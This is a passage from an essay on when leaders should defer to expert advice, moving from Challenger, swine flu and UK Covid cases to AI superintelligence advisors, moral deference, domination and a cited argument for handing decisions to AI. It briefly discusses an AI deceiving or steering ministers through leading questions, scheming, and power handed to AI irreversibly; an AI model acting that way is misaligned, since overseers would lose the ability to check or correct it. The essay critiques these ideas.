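Better evidence existed, but the engineers and NASA had compared only the flights with seal damage. When the Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage, it found seal problems on all four of the coldest flights and on three of the other twenty. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with problems would have been about one in 300.

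The people who gave final approval did not hear Thiokol's objections. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but he did not mention the seals. Mulloy later testified that the launch had broken no formal rule and that people at his level had settled the question. William Lucas, the director of Mulloy's centre, asked about the seals at five in the morning and was told that everyone had agreed there was no problem. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Aldrich, the launch director and two other top officials told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of the objections.

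NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Mulloy's centre, treats the commission's account as one interpretation among others, though it has dominated discussion. Mulloy insisted that he had reported earlier seal damage up the whole chain of command. The commission found no mention of that damage in the reviews for this flight.

### Britain: what "following the science" left out

In March 2020 Boris Johnson's government repeatedly said it was following the science. Its scientific advisers did not recommend a lockdown in the first half of that month. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned on 9 March that people might tire of restrictions that came too early. In October 2021 two House of Commons committees concluded in *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* that the slow, gradual approach had been a deliberate policy that official scientific advisers had proposed and the government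 had adopted.

The advice then changed within days. By the weekend of 14 March, aides in Downing Street had concluded that the existing plan would overwhelm the hospitals. On 16 March the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the main panel of scientists advising the government, called for further social distancing as soon as possible. Johnson asked people that day to avoid unnecessary contact but did not order a lockdown until 23 March.

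He also told the public on 16 March that cases could double every five or six days. Later estimates put the doubling time at about three days. Over a week, infections that double every five and a half days grow 2.4-fold, while those that double every three days grow fivefold. A week's delay therefore led to about twice as many infections as ministers had reason to expect.

In November 2025, the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, described the response as often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Hallett found that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what all four UK governments did and failed to do. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths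 in England during the first wave, an average of roughly 3,300 for each day of delay.

The figure comes from a model, since nobody could observe what an earlier lockdown in England would have done. It covers only the first wave, so it leaves out the effects of an earlier lockdown on later waves and on people's schooling and income. But it gives an idea of how much harm can result when leaders follow experts who are slow to change their minds.

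Ministers met their scientific advisers regularly and could ask whatever they liked, but the slogan "following the science" suggested that science could answer a question that was partly about values. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people a lockdown will save, but they have no special authority on how much education or income a country should give up to save them. SAGE did not assess the economic costs. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland provided little check on the decision in London because, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found, they relied too heavily on the UK government to lead.

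### Packages, silence and summaries

In three of these crises, the advice combined choices that leaders could have made separately. Sencer combined making the vaccine with using it, the Chiefs combined destroying missiles with destroying an air force, and British ministers treated a scientific forecast as a policy. Experts may combine choices without meaning to manipulate anyone. Paul O'Neill, Ford's deputy budget director, asked why the president should decide twice when he had so little time. But Ford would have known more by the second decision, because between March and October 1976 he could have seen whether the virus had appeared anywhere outside Fort Dix.

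Experts sometimes have good reason to combine several measures in one recommendation, as Kennedy found when he tried to separate the parts of the air strike. So a leader can't assume that every recommendation contains a more limited option. Kennedy could still ask about each part and find out why the experts thought it depended on the others. Alexander's question about the vaccine served the same purpose and required no knowledge of virology.

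Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each of ten experts, thinking independently, has a 30% chance of opposing a doubtful plan, all ten will sincerely support it only about 3% of the time. So when all ten tell a leader they support it, some are probably withholding objections or following the others. Ford's guests kept quiet because they thought he had already decided. After Thiokol reversed its advice, a NASA official asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly writes that he was so upset by then that he doesn't remember hearing the question.

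Even when advisers sincerely agree, they may agree on only part of the question. SAGE's minutes for 13 March 2020 record that its members were unanimous that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak. A second peak did come, but the forecast did not settle whether suppression was worthwhile, and the government chose suppression ten days after the meeting.

Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) lists open recruitment to SAGE among the inquiry's recommendations for widening the range of experts. This would help only if the new members spoke up, and Alexander's case shows that a dissenting adviser may still have no effect. McNamara's practice of listing the drawbacks of the option he preferred may be more useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to disagree.

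Advice also changes as people pass it on. In 1976 a warning of a possible swine flu epidemic became a warning of a certain one within five days. In 1986 a recommendation against launching the space shuttle Challenger became, overnight, a concern that engineers had resolved. Both changes supported the action favoured by the people passing on the advice. The trial of Italian scientists over official reassurances before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake also gives others a reason to exaggerate a danger.

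A warning can get lost even if no single official distorts it much. If each of four managers has an 80% chance of passing it on, it will reach the top only 41% of the time. Managers have to spare their superiors technical details many times a day, and Mulloy thought this was one that his team had already dealt with.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Calling Kennedy wise and Ford foolish because of how their decisions turned out would be outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decider could have known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision, made with the same information, as better when the patient survived.

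A single result is usually weak evidence of how carefully a decision was made. Suppose careful decisions end in disaster 10% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, and that we start out thinking a decision equally likely to be either. A disaster raises the probability that the decision was careless from 50% to 67%, while a good result lowers it only to 47%.

Kennedy's blockade could have ended badly. On 27 October, American ships enforcing it dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. If its crew had fired, the blockade might now be the standard example of a president who ignored his generals and drifted into war, as LeMay had predicted. In hindsight, the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba count against the Chiefs' advice, but neither side in the argument knew about them.

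Ford might likewise have become a hero if the virus had spread. Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledge that they wrote with hindsight. The fairest criticism of the swine flu decision would apply even if the epidemic had come, because Ford would still have decided without hearing any odds, a warning about serious side effects or an answer to Alexander's question.

The Challenger decision was also flawed regardless of its outcome, because the people responsible for the launch did not know that the makers of the shuttle's boosters had advised against it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, made a related point to Boisjoly. If the engineers had "proved" that the seals would fail in the cold, they would have been wrong about most of them, because five of the six booster joints held.

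In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's announcement, Hallett acknowledged that ministers had to decide under extreme pressure and that there was often "no right answer or good outcome". Her strongest criticism concerns the week after 16 March, when the government's own scientists had already called for stricter measures.

Famous cases are a biased sample as well. NASA had postponed the same launch the day before because of crosswinds, but few people remember that or ask whether the delay was necessary. Few books are written about presidents who successfully followed routine advice. If leaders refused good advice 95 times and bad advice five times, the five might well become the stories later leaders learned from. The engineers and NASA made a similar mistake the night before the accident, when they studied the flights with damaged seals and left out those where nothing had gone wrong.

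These four cases therefore show how advice can go wrong, but we can't use them to work out how often it does, or whether leaders do better on average when they follow experts or when they overrule them.

### Would any of this hold for a superintelligence?

Kennedy's refusal to bomb Cuba is the best-known argument for letting a political leader overrule the experts, but it is the case that applies least to a superintelligence. Kennedy could understand everything the Chiefs told him, he had rival advisers of similar ability, and he probably understood Soviet politics better than LeMay did. A superintelligence would understand both bombing and Khrushchev better than the president or any of his advisers. A president who rejected its forecast because he was sure the Russians would react differently would usually be wrong.

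He would still have had one good reason to refuse, because even perfectly accurate odds would not have settled how much risk of nuclear war to accept.

An AI adviser would probably prevent some of these failures. It would not have compared only the flights with damaged seals, and it would have had an answer to Alexander's question. It could also read the original reports and brief the leader directly, as in Shulman's imagined COVID-19 response, so Boisjoly's warning would not have to pass through a chain of managers to reach Aldrich. The warning would reach the launch director as long as the AI was honest and people had not told it to leave such details out.

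But the cases offer little guidance on an advisor that means to deceive. Sencer pushed his plan hard, but his colleagues thought he wanted to make the strongest case for something he believed in. LeMay told Kennedy exactly what he wanted to do. The mistakes came from overconfidence, haste and silence, and other people could find them afterwards. William Rogers and Heather Hallett were lawyers who could work out, with some help, what the engineers and epidemiologists had got wrong. A lawyer investigating a superintelligence's mistake might have to rely on another AI to explain it.

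Outcome bias would also distort how people judged such an advisor. If a government rejected sound advice and was lucky, voters might conclude that overruling the AI was wise. When sound advice led to a disaster through bad luck, that disaster might become better known than thousands of successes.

Separating the parts of a recommendation would still help, because leaders can do it without being as clever as the advisor. Ministers could ask an AI which parts they must decide today, which can wait, and what event would change its advice. They could then check for that event themselves, such as a virus appearing in a second city, without understanding the virus. They could also ask for separate odds of spread and severity, and read the AI's own words and figures instead of an official's summary. A dishonest AI could give false answers, but it would have to make claims that people could later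 compare with events.

Leaders could also decide in advance who has to prove what. Thiokol's managers let the burden of proof shift during a tense evening call, and a superintelligence would be much more persuasive than Mulloy. A rule that people had adopted when they were calm would be harder to argue away. The rule should depend on which mistake would be worse. Waiting for proof of safety is sensible when it only delays a launch by a few days. In the cabinet's epidemic, the wave would be over before a trial could finish, so waiting for proof would lead to 100,000 deaths.

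The most reliable protection in the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme was monitoring people after their injections. The government had set up what Neustadt and Fineberg call a better surveillance system than any before it, and it detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a danger nobody had mentioned to Ford. Officials stopped the programme within eleven weeks of starting it, before they understood how the vaccine might cause paralysis. A cabinet could also monitor the results of following a superintelligence's advice and stop if it found harm, provided that the harm appeared gradually and that people independent of the AI did the monitoring.

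## What is lost when people follow advice that is right?

Monitoring protects people when following advice does harm, but some philosophers think people lose something by deferring even when the advice is right and the advisor is honest.

Suppose the cabinet has decided to give the new vaccine to 10,000 people and watch them for two weeks before releasing it to everyone. It could choose army conscripts, who must turn up if ordered but are at little risk from the disease. Or it could ask for volunteers over 70, who have the most to gain from protection but are the most likely to die if the vaccine does harm. The AI recommends the older volunteers. Assume this is the right choice morally as well as medically, and that ministers accept it without understanding why it is right.

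### Doing right without knowing why

Most people would take a friend's word that animals can feel pain, but it seems odder to give up meat merely because the friend says that eating it is wrong. The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks the friend's word can give you moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities, including explaining in your own words why an act is right and working out what would be right in a similar case. If only 3,000 volunteers came forward, a minister who understood why the older ones should go first, perhaps because they agreed freely and stood to benefit, could work out what to do, while one who had only the AI's word would have to ask again.

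Hills also thinks that an act done on someone else's word lacks moral worth. Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives it only because someone told him it was right. He does the right thing and may mean well, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

David Enoch argues the opposite in *Moral Deference* (2014). He thinks we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so we must sometimes defer to whoever is likelier to be right. Suppose ministers would choose the right group 70% of the time and the AI 95% of the time. If ministers follow their own judgement instead of the AI's, the people they expose to danger face a 30% risk of being wronged instead of 5%. Those people could fairly complain that ministers had taken a needless risk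 with their lives.

Enoch has the better argument for a leader in an emergency. It would be self-indulgent for a minister to put other people at greater risk for the sake of the minister's own moral worth and understanding. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes the related point that understanding may be better than mere knowledge, but this is no reason to ignore reliable testimony. Hills herself concedes that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and do it.

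She retells the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising all but the most blatant cases. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why.

A harder question for Enoch is how the cabinet could know that the AI was right 95% of the time. Ministers can compare its forecasts with later events, but no later event will prove that the older volunteers were the right choice. Hills notes that there are no accredited moral experts and that people disagree a great deal about morality, though she adds that this is also a reason to doubt one's own judgement. Ministers could test the AI on easy moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, but it could give sensible answers to all of them and still be mistaken about the hard ones. The case for deferring is therefore clearest when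 ministers know of a specific flaw in their own judgement, as Peter did. A minister whose son is one of the conscripts has good reason to let someone else choose, even without knowing how reliable the AI is on moral questions.

Robert Howell thinks the problem lies in people's characters. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), he imagines an app that answers moral questions. He accepts that people who would otherwise have great difficulty learning the answer should perhaps almost always defer, but he thinks it would still have been better to know it without deferring. A belief taken from an app may be unconnected to the person's feelings, motives or other beliefs. For example, a minister who chose the older volunteers on the AI's advice, and felt nothing for them, might be slow to help when some of them fell ill. Hills replies that moral intuitions can be just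 as isolated, and that trusting a reliable source may be a first step towards beliefs that fit together.

Enoch also suggests why deference seems wrong even when it is justified. We want people to care about what makes an act right, such as the fear and pain of particular volunteers, and someone who defers may care only about doing whatever is right. He thinks any evidence that an act is wrong makes us uneasy in the same way if it doesn't indicate why the act is wrong.

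Jonathan Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* offers the most useful compromise, which is to separate forming a moral belief from keeping it. On this view, someone can go on believing a fact such as where arctic foxes live for 20 years because another person told them. But if another person's word is still their only reason, after 20 years, for believing it is wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction, they have failed to make that belief their own. Knutzen thinks an urgent decision can justify deferring, but that people should normally think the question through afterwards.

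On this view, ministers could follow the AI today and ask it to explain its reasons once the volunteers were safe. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that a speaker can give a listener understanding as well as knowledge if the two work together in this way. A patient superintelligence might be the best moral teacher anyone has had. But a cabinet that received five moral recommendations a week and had time to think through only one would have more than 200 unexamined recommendations after a year. Knutzen accepts that reflection takes time people may need for other things, so ministers would have to pick the questions most likely to come up again. Some of the AI's reasons might also be too complicated for anyone to follow.

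### Letting others think for us

Kant's essay "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784) describes people who could think for themselves but are too lazy or too timid to do it. They use a book in place of their own understanding and a pastor in place of their own conscience, and they let a doctor choose their diet. Their guardians warn them that walking alone is dangerous, but Kant says they would learn to do it after a few falls.

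One reply is that choosing a good advisor is itself an exercise of judgement. A patient who compares several doctors, chooses one and leaves when the treatment fails is thinking for himself. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) describe Theodore, who wants to invest his savings for retirement but doesn't want to learn how. They see nothing wrong with his leaving most of the decisions to a trusted advisor, human or artificial. However, they think that someone who systematically deferred to an AI on serious ethical choices, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of himself.

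The reply also works only while people keep judging the advisor. Kant allowed that a person might put off enlightenment for a time, but thought nobody had the right to renounce it for good, least of all on behalf of later generations. He was arguing against churches that wanted to bind their successors to a fixed creed. By the same reasoning, a cabinet may follow an AI's advice for years, but may not pass a permanent law requiring future cabinets to follow it.

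Kant thought that people could sometimes obey and still think for themselves. He wrote that an army officer must carry out his orders but should be free to criticise them in public as a scholar. A minister could likewise release a vaccine on an AI's advice and publish an article arguing that the advice was mistaken. Kant's remark about learning from a few falls is less helpful to a cabinet, because one mistake might kill 300,000 people. His complaint is strongest where mistakes do little enough harm that people can learn from them.

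Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose AI software that they think would increase people's autonomy by advising them. Users would state their values, or answer questions until the software could infer them, and it would rank their options accordingly. It would give advice of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". In a public health emergency, it could look for the most effective policy that still respected privacy and liberty as far as possible.

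One argument for taking advice is that people often fall short of their own standards. Outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. Sudden outbreaks frighten politicians more than familiar diseases do. An advisor that pointed out the inconsistency would help officials act on values they already held. It might also lead them to revise those values. Suppose someone wants to do as much good as possible, and their advisor recommends giving away half their income. They may decide to give a third, or conclude that they never really held the principle.

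*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) points out that people's values change and are often not explicit. A cabinet that ranked liberty above speed in January might change its mind in March, when the hospitals were full. The advisor could ask again, but its recommendation would still depend on how it interpreted the answer. If ministers said they wanted to protect vulnerable people, the advisor could take that as a reason to vaccinate the older volunteers first, because they need protection most, or to use the conscripts, because the vaccine is less likely to kill them. The advisor makes part of the moral judgement itself when it chooses between these readings.

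The proposal also has a limit that matters more to governments than to private citizens. Giubilini and Savulescu would add "moral filters" to stop the advisor from, for instance, recommending that anyone be killed. They accept that this would make it unreliable in the very rare cases where killing is justified. But a government at war faces such cases every day, and deciding who should take an untested vaccine first is similar.

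### A kind master

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor leaves users free to ignore it. For the political philosopher Philip Pettit, whether they were free would also depend on what else it had the power to do. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. The slave of a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. In a later book Pettit gives the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but under the law of the time he could stop whenever he chose.

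Pettit does not count honest advice as interference, because it leaves people's options as they were. But he does count deceiving people, shaping their desires by non-rational means and deciding which options they consider. A superintelligence could do all three very well. If it could do so whenever it chose and nobody could stop it, a cabinet it advised would be at its mercy even if the advice was always honest.

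A right to refuse the advice would remove some of this dependence, provided that ministers could use it without causing great harm. An employee with savings and two other job offers depends much less on her boss than one whose family would go hungry if she left, though both have the right to resign. A cabinet would be in the poorer employee's position if switching off its AI would lead to 50,000 deaths. The right also doesn't protect against manipulation, because people who don't know that an advisor has misled them have no reason to refuse. In politics, Pettit's remedy for domination is to give the people affected control over those in power, for instance through elections, courts and a free press. People would need similar control over the AI, including the practical ability to replace it.

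Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, people would have lost very little freedom if the chance that the AI would ever abuse its power were one in a million. Pettit answers that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master, since flattery makes punishment less likely.

Pettit's answer is less convincing when the power belongs to an aligned AI, whose aims would not depend on its mood or on flattery. Perhaps living with such an AI would be more like living with a stable climate than with a master. But if a company or a government could retrain it, people would depend on the goodwill of that company or government. If nobody could retrain it, people would avoid that dependence but could not correct the AI if its aims turned out to be wrong.

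Another critic, Thomas Simpson, argued in 2017 that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, because in any society a large enough group could band together against anyone. It therefore seems better to treat domination as a matter of degree. Even then, domination is the hardest of these losses to remedy while people continue to use the AI, because ministers can recover understanding by asking for reasons, but no explanation would reduce the AI's power over them.

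### Judgement that nobody practises

A people that wanted to replace its advisor would also need leaders who could manage without it. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, warned in 2015 of "moral deskilling". Factory machines made many craftsmen's skills obsolete, and she fears that other machines could do the same to moral judgement. Following Aristotle, she thinks people learn to judge what to do well through long practice in real situations, so they may never learn if machines handle those situations. One of her examples is war, where soldiers could lose practice in deciding when not to kill. She also says technology could improve moral skills.

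Nobody has measured whether advice from AI erodes moral judgement, and the evidence on doctors' skill at finding growths is inconclusive. Even if the loss is real, it doesn't follow that leaders should sometimes ignore good advice to stay in practice. Suppose a government makes 1,000 important decisions, and the AI is available for 980 of them and right about 99% of those. Suppose also that, without the AI, ministers are right 70% of the time if they stay in practice and 55% if they don't.

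| What ministers do | Expected mistakes in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI when it is available | about 19 |
| Decide every tenth case themselves | about 44 |
| Always follow the AI but practise on past or invented cases | about 16 |

Deciding real cases for practice causes far more mistakes than it prevents. Practising in exercises, as pilots do in simulators, avoids the extra mistakes. Practising on real decisions would be worthwhile only if exercises taught too little and the 20 cases without the AI mattered much more than the rest, for example because an enemy had disabled it at the start of a war.

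Erler and Müller consider a more radical reply, that an AI could become part of its user's mind. According to the extended mind thesis, this can happen when an aid is always at hand and its user accepts what it provides more or less automatically. If the thesis is true, a minister whose AI reasons well about ethics is reasoning well himself. They note that the thesis is controversial. It also has an awkward consequence for a government, since the AI could become part of a minister's mind only if he accepted its advice without carefully checking it.

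Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, want an AI that improves its users' judgement instead of replacing it. They reject what they call exhaustive enhancement, in which people simply follow a machine's moral judgements, partly because people would never agree on which ethical theory to build into it. They also argue that computers lack the emotional sensitivity to notice when a new situation calls for a new judgement, because computers rely on parameters that someone set in advance. The point about preset parameters describes today's AI models poorly, since they learn from examples and often surprise their developers. Whether these models have anything like feelings is still an open question.

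Lara and Deckers also fear that obeying machines would end moral progress. If people had left moral decisions to a machine in the nineteenth century, it might have preserved that century's views of slavery and of women. A superintelligence might instead be morally ahead of its users. If one had told a parliament of slave owners in 1780 to free every slave at once, they would probably have refused, which supports Enoch's view that they should have deferred. But neither they nor a modern cabinet could easily have distinguished such advice from an equally shocking recommendation that really was monstrous.

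Their own proposal is an assistant modelled on Socrates, who taught mainly by asking questions. It would have no ethical position of its own. It would supply facts, point out vague concepts and bad arguments, and advise users on how to carry out what they had decided. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara develops the idea under the name SocrAI and argues that earlier designs do too little for users' autonomy.

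| Design | What the AI would do in the vaccine case | What ministers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enhancement | Choose the group by the designer's ethics | Obey |
| Artificial moral advisor | Find the group that best fits the ministers' stated values | State their values, then accept or reject the result |
| Socratic assistant | Ask whether conscripts can really consent, and what ministers would want for their own parents | Work out the answer |

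Ministers who had been through the Socratic questioning could explain their decision to the volunteers' families in their own words, and would be better prepared for the next decision. But on the earlier figures, each day's delay in releasing the vaccine causes about 430 more deaths, so three days of discussion would have to improve the decision enough to save about 1,300 lives. A sensible cabinet would hold such discussions before an epidemic and use the faster advisor during one.

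Questions can also lead people to a particular answer. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates guides an enslaved boy to a result in geometry by asking him questions, many of which need only a yes. The boy comes to see that the result is true. A superintelligence could use the same technique on ministers who could not tell good reasons from bad ones, and they would believe they had reached its conclusion by themselves. So a Socratic assistant may help people practise using their judgement, but it does little to protect them if its questions are dishonest.

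### Who answers for the outcome?

Even right advice can end badly. Suppose the vaccine is among the one in ten that do harm, and 300 of the older volunteers die. Their families will want to know who is to blame.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. The makers and operators of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do, and punishing the machine makes little sense, so there may be nobody we can justly blame.

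A minister who signs an order without being able to assess the advice behind it is in much the same position as Matthias's operator. It seems fairer to hold ministers responsible for how they came to rely on the AI than for the AI's reasoning, just as someone who lends a friend a car without checking the brakes is to blame even if he didn't know they were faulty. Ministers should be able to show that they found out whether anyone had tested the AI on questions like this one, and that they arranged for doctors to watch the volunteers.

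If ministers took all reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the 300 deaths. The government can still compensate the families. After the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, the US government agreed to pay people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome from the vaccine, without requiring them to prove negligence.

In practice, people often blame the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her examples a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator light led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, yet much of the early blame fell on them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors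 of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. Automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they made serious errors and stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died.

Powerful people can probably pass the blame on more easily than others. In Shulman's account, a president can protect himself by citing the AI. The same excuse may not work for a nurse who gave the injections or a junior official who approved the list of volunteers. To prevent this, investigators would have to ask who actually controlled the decision, including whoever chose the AI and the company that supplied it.

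In an Italian case, courts divided responsibility between experts and the official who spoke for them. In early 2009 hundreds of small tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, and a local technician alarmed people by predicting a large earthquake. On 31 March six scientists and engineers met there with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, De Bernardinis said that, according to scientists, the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

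Some families in L'Aquila customarily left the house after a strong tremor and spent the night outside. Relatives of the victims testified that on the night of the earthquake their families had stayed indoors, despite two tremors in the hours before it, because of what officials had said. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter for assessing the risk carelessly and reassuring the public without good reason, and sentenced them to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, although the men were not charged with failing to predict one.

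An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both rulings in 2015. The courts held the official responsible for his own reassurance but did not blame the experts whose authority he had invoked.

The reassurance also took a decision away from the people at risk. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a severe earthquake to one in 1,000 on any given night. The government might reasonably have decided against evacuating the city, while a family in an old stone house might reasonably have slept in the car. Families who heard there was no danger could not weigh the risk for themselves. If a cabinet relied on a superintelligence, a public record of the AI's exact words would let people make such choices. It would also let a court compare what the AI had advised with what ministers had told the public.

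Such a record would also expose leaders who refused good advice, as Shulman wants. Ministers who held back the vaccine might still have had a defensible reason, such as an unwillingness to risk the worst outcome, but pride or a failure to read the recommendation would not be defensible. A fair inquiry would ask the same questions of ministers who followed the AI and ministers who refused.

John Danaher argued in 2022 that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome. Some choices are tragic, because every option wrongs somebody, and the people who make them may carry the guilt for life. Letting a machine decide could spare them that. A minister who had to choose between old people and conscripts might be grateful. But the families of the 300 volunteers could reasonably want someone who had made the choice, could tell them why, and was sorry.

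## Should humans keep the last word if the advisor decides better?

A minister who signs the order gives bereaved families someone to hold responsible, but that seems a weak reason to leave ministers in charge if an AI would decide better and fewer people would die. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions itself. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics writer who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

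### The case for a handoff

People are only moderately honest, fair or kind, partly because evolution did not select them for goodness. Developers could in principle give an AI as much of any virtue as they liked. Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's models are already nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude's preferences were stable enough for it to be president, he suspects he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. A superintelligence would also be far better at solving hard problems, such as stopping a small group from destroying a civilisation with a new technology, and could respond to dangers that develop faster than people can think.

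The claim about virtue has the least support. An AI trained to please users will seem nice in conversation even if it isn't virtuous. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2's restraint largely disappeared in scenarios with a deadline.

Bentham's Bulldog wants an AI that reasons about moral questions and changes its mind when it finds a good argument, rather than one that simply applies present-day values. Almost every past society did something that now seems monstrous, such as torturing prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. One possible error is our neglect of wild animals, which make up nearly all the creatures that can suffer. Most people have never thought about whether these animals' suffering matters.

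People mostly correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, so the errors left for an AI to point out will tend to be the ones they least want to hear about. If it told them that the suffering of wild animals was an emergency, for example, they would probably ignore it. An AI that could only advise would then have little effect on the errors people most need help correcting.

Moral errors could also become more serious as technology makes larger projects possible. Suppose people could create either a population of 10 billion with a welfare of 50 each, or a population of a trillion with a welfare of 1 each. If only total welfare matters, the larger population is better, by 1,000 billion to 500 billion. A "critical-level" theory instead values each life at its welfare minus a threshold, say 10. The smaller population is then worth 400 billion and the larger one minus 9,000 billion. Philosophers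 have not settled which theory is right. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future not guided by any moral theory would achieve less than 1% of the value of the best one.

He would not hand over power yet. He first wants strong evidence that the AI is not scheming, that it is good at philosophy, and that its preferences are stable but open to revision. He also wants it to have made good decisions where less was at stake, for example by running a company. People would then make high-stakes decisions in consultation with it for a time, so he too favours an advisory arrangement, but as a trial that ends once the AI is far better than people. Greenblatt expects competition to push people towards something similar whether or not they think it wise.

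Bentham's Bulldog suggests checking that the AI is good at philosophy by surveying professional philosophers and designing tests. But he concedes in a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified.

He also says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process something like a constitutional convention. This conflicts with his main reason for a handoff, because people would be most likely to take power back when the AI did something they hated, and he thinks people would hate many of the most important decisions. An interview published by Forethought raises the alternative, that we should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. That would prevent people from undoing good but unpopular decisions, and also from removing an AI whose ethics had turned out to be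 wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control carries a similar risk, because people have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. That is true, but a government that keeps power can still hand it over later, while one that hands it over may need the AI's cooperation to get it back.

### A veto over Magnus Carlsen

Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a superintelligence to an amateur's veto over the moves of former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would make Carlsen play worse. Chess also offers evidence about such partnerships, because people have played alongside programs stronger than themselves for about twenty years.

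Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" chess tournaments admitted people, programs and teams of both, known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although the programs were already stronger than any human. Their human members did not have to be great players. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) cites research suggesting that once players had strong programs, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well, and skill at choosing and configuring the programs mattered more.

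Even then, the teams did not clearly lead on every measure. Kenneth Regan, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared 850 freestyle performances with a similar number by programs playing alone in the same years, using a later program as the judge. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the judge's choice of move, but the teams' average error was slightly larger than the programs'.

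In a comment that avturchin quotes on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the era of "centaur" chess teams, which paired a human with a computer, lasted barely a decade before the human became a liability. The human had often contributed by choosing which program to follow when two disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice too.

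Human planning mattered for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult any program. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning a game in 2017 with a new move he had prepared in advance, which both people and programs had overlooked. He thinks newer neural-network programs have nearly eliminated such opportunities. When he won the 32nd world championship, he won only two games, one of them because his opponent made a clerical error. In another game, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn, but the game ended in a draw.

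The next championship ended in August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other ten were wins only because a player had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten people shared the title.

These draws don't prove that people add nothing, since both sides in every game had a human and a program. Testing that would require matching human-program teams against the same programs playing alone. A commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* proposed such a test, but nobody in the discussion could cite one.

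Shoresh and Loewenstein came closer with a chess simulation. They paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. When the partners were similar in strength, Maia alone scored 40% of the available points against a common opponent, Leela alone scored 35%, and the best team scored 54%. The gain shrank when Leela was somewhat stronger than Maia and vanished when it was much stronger.

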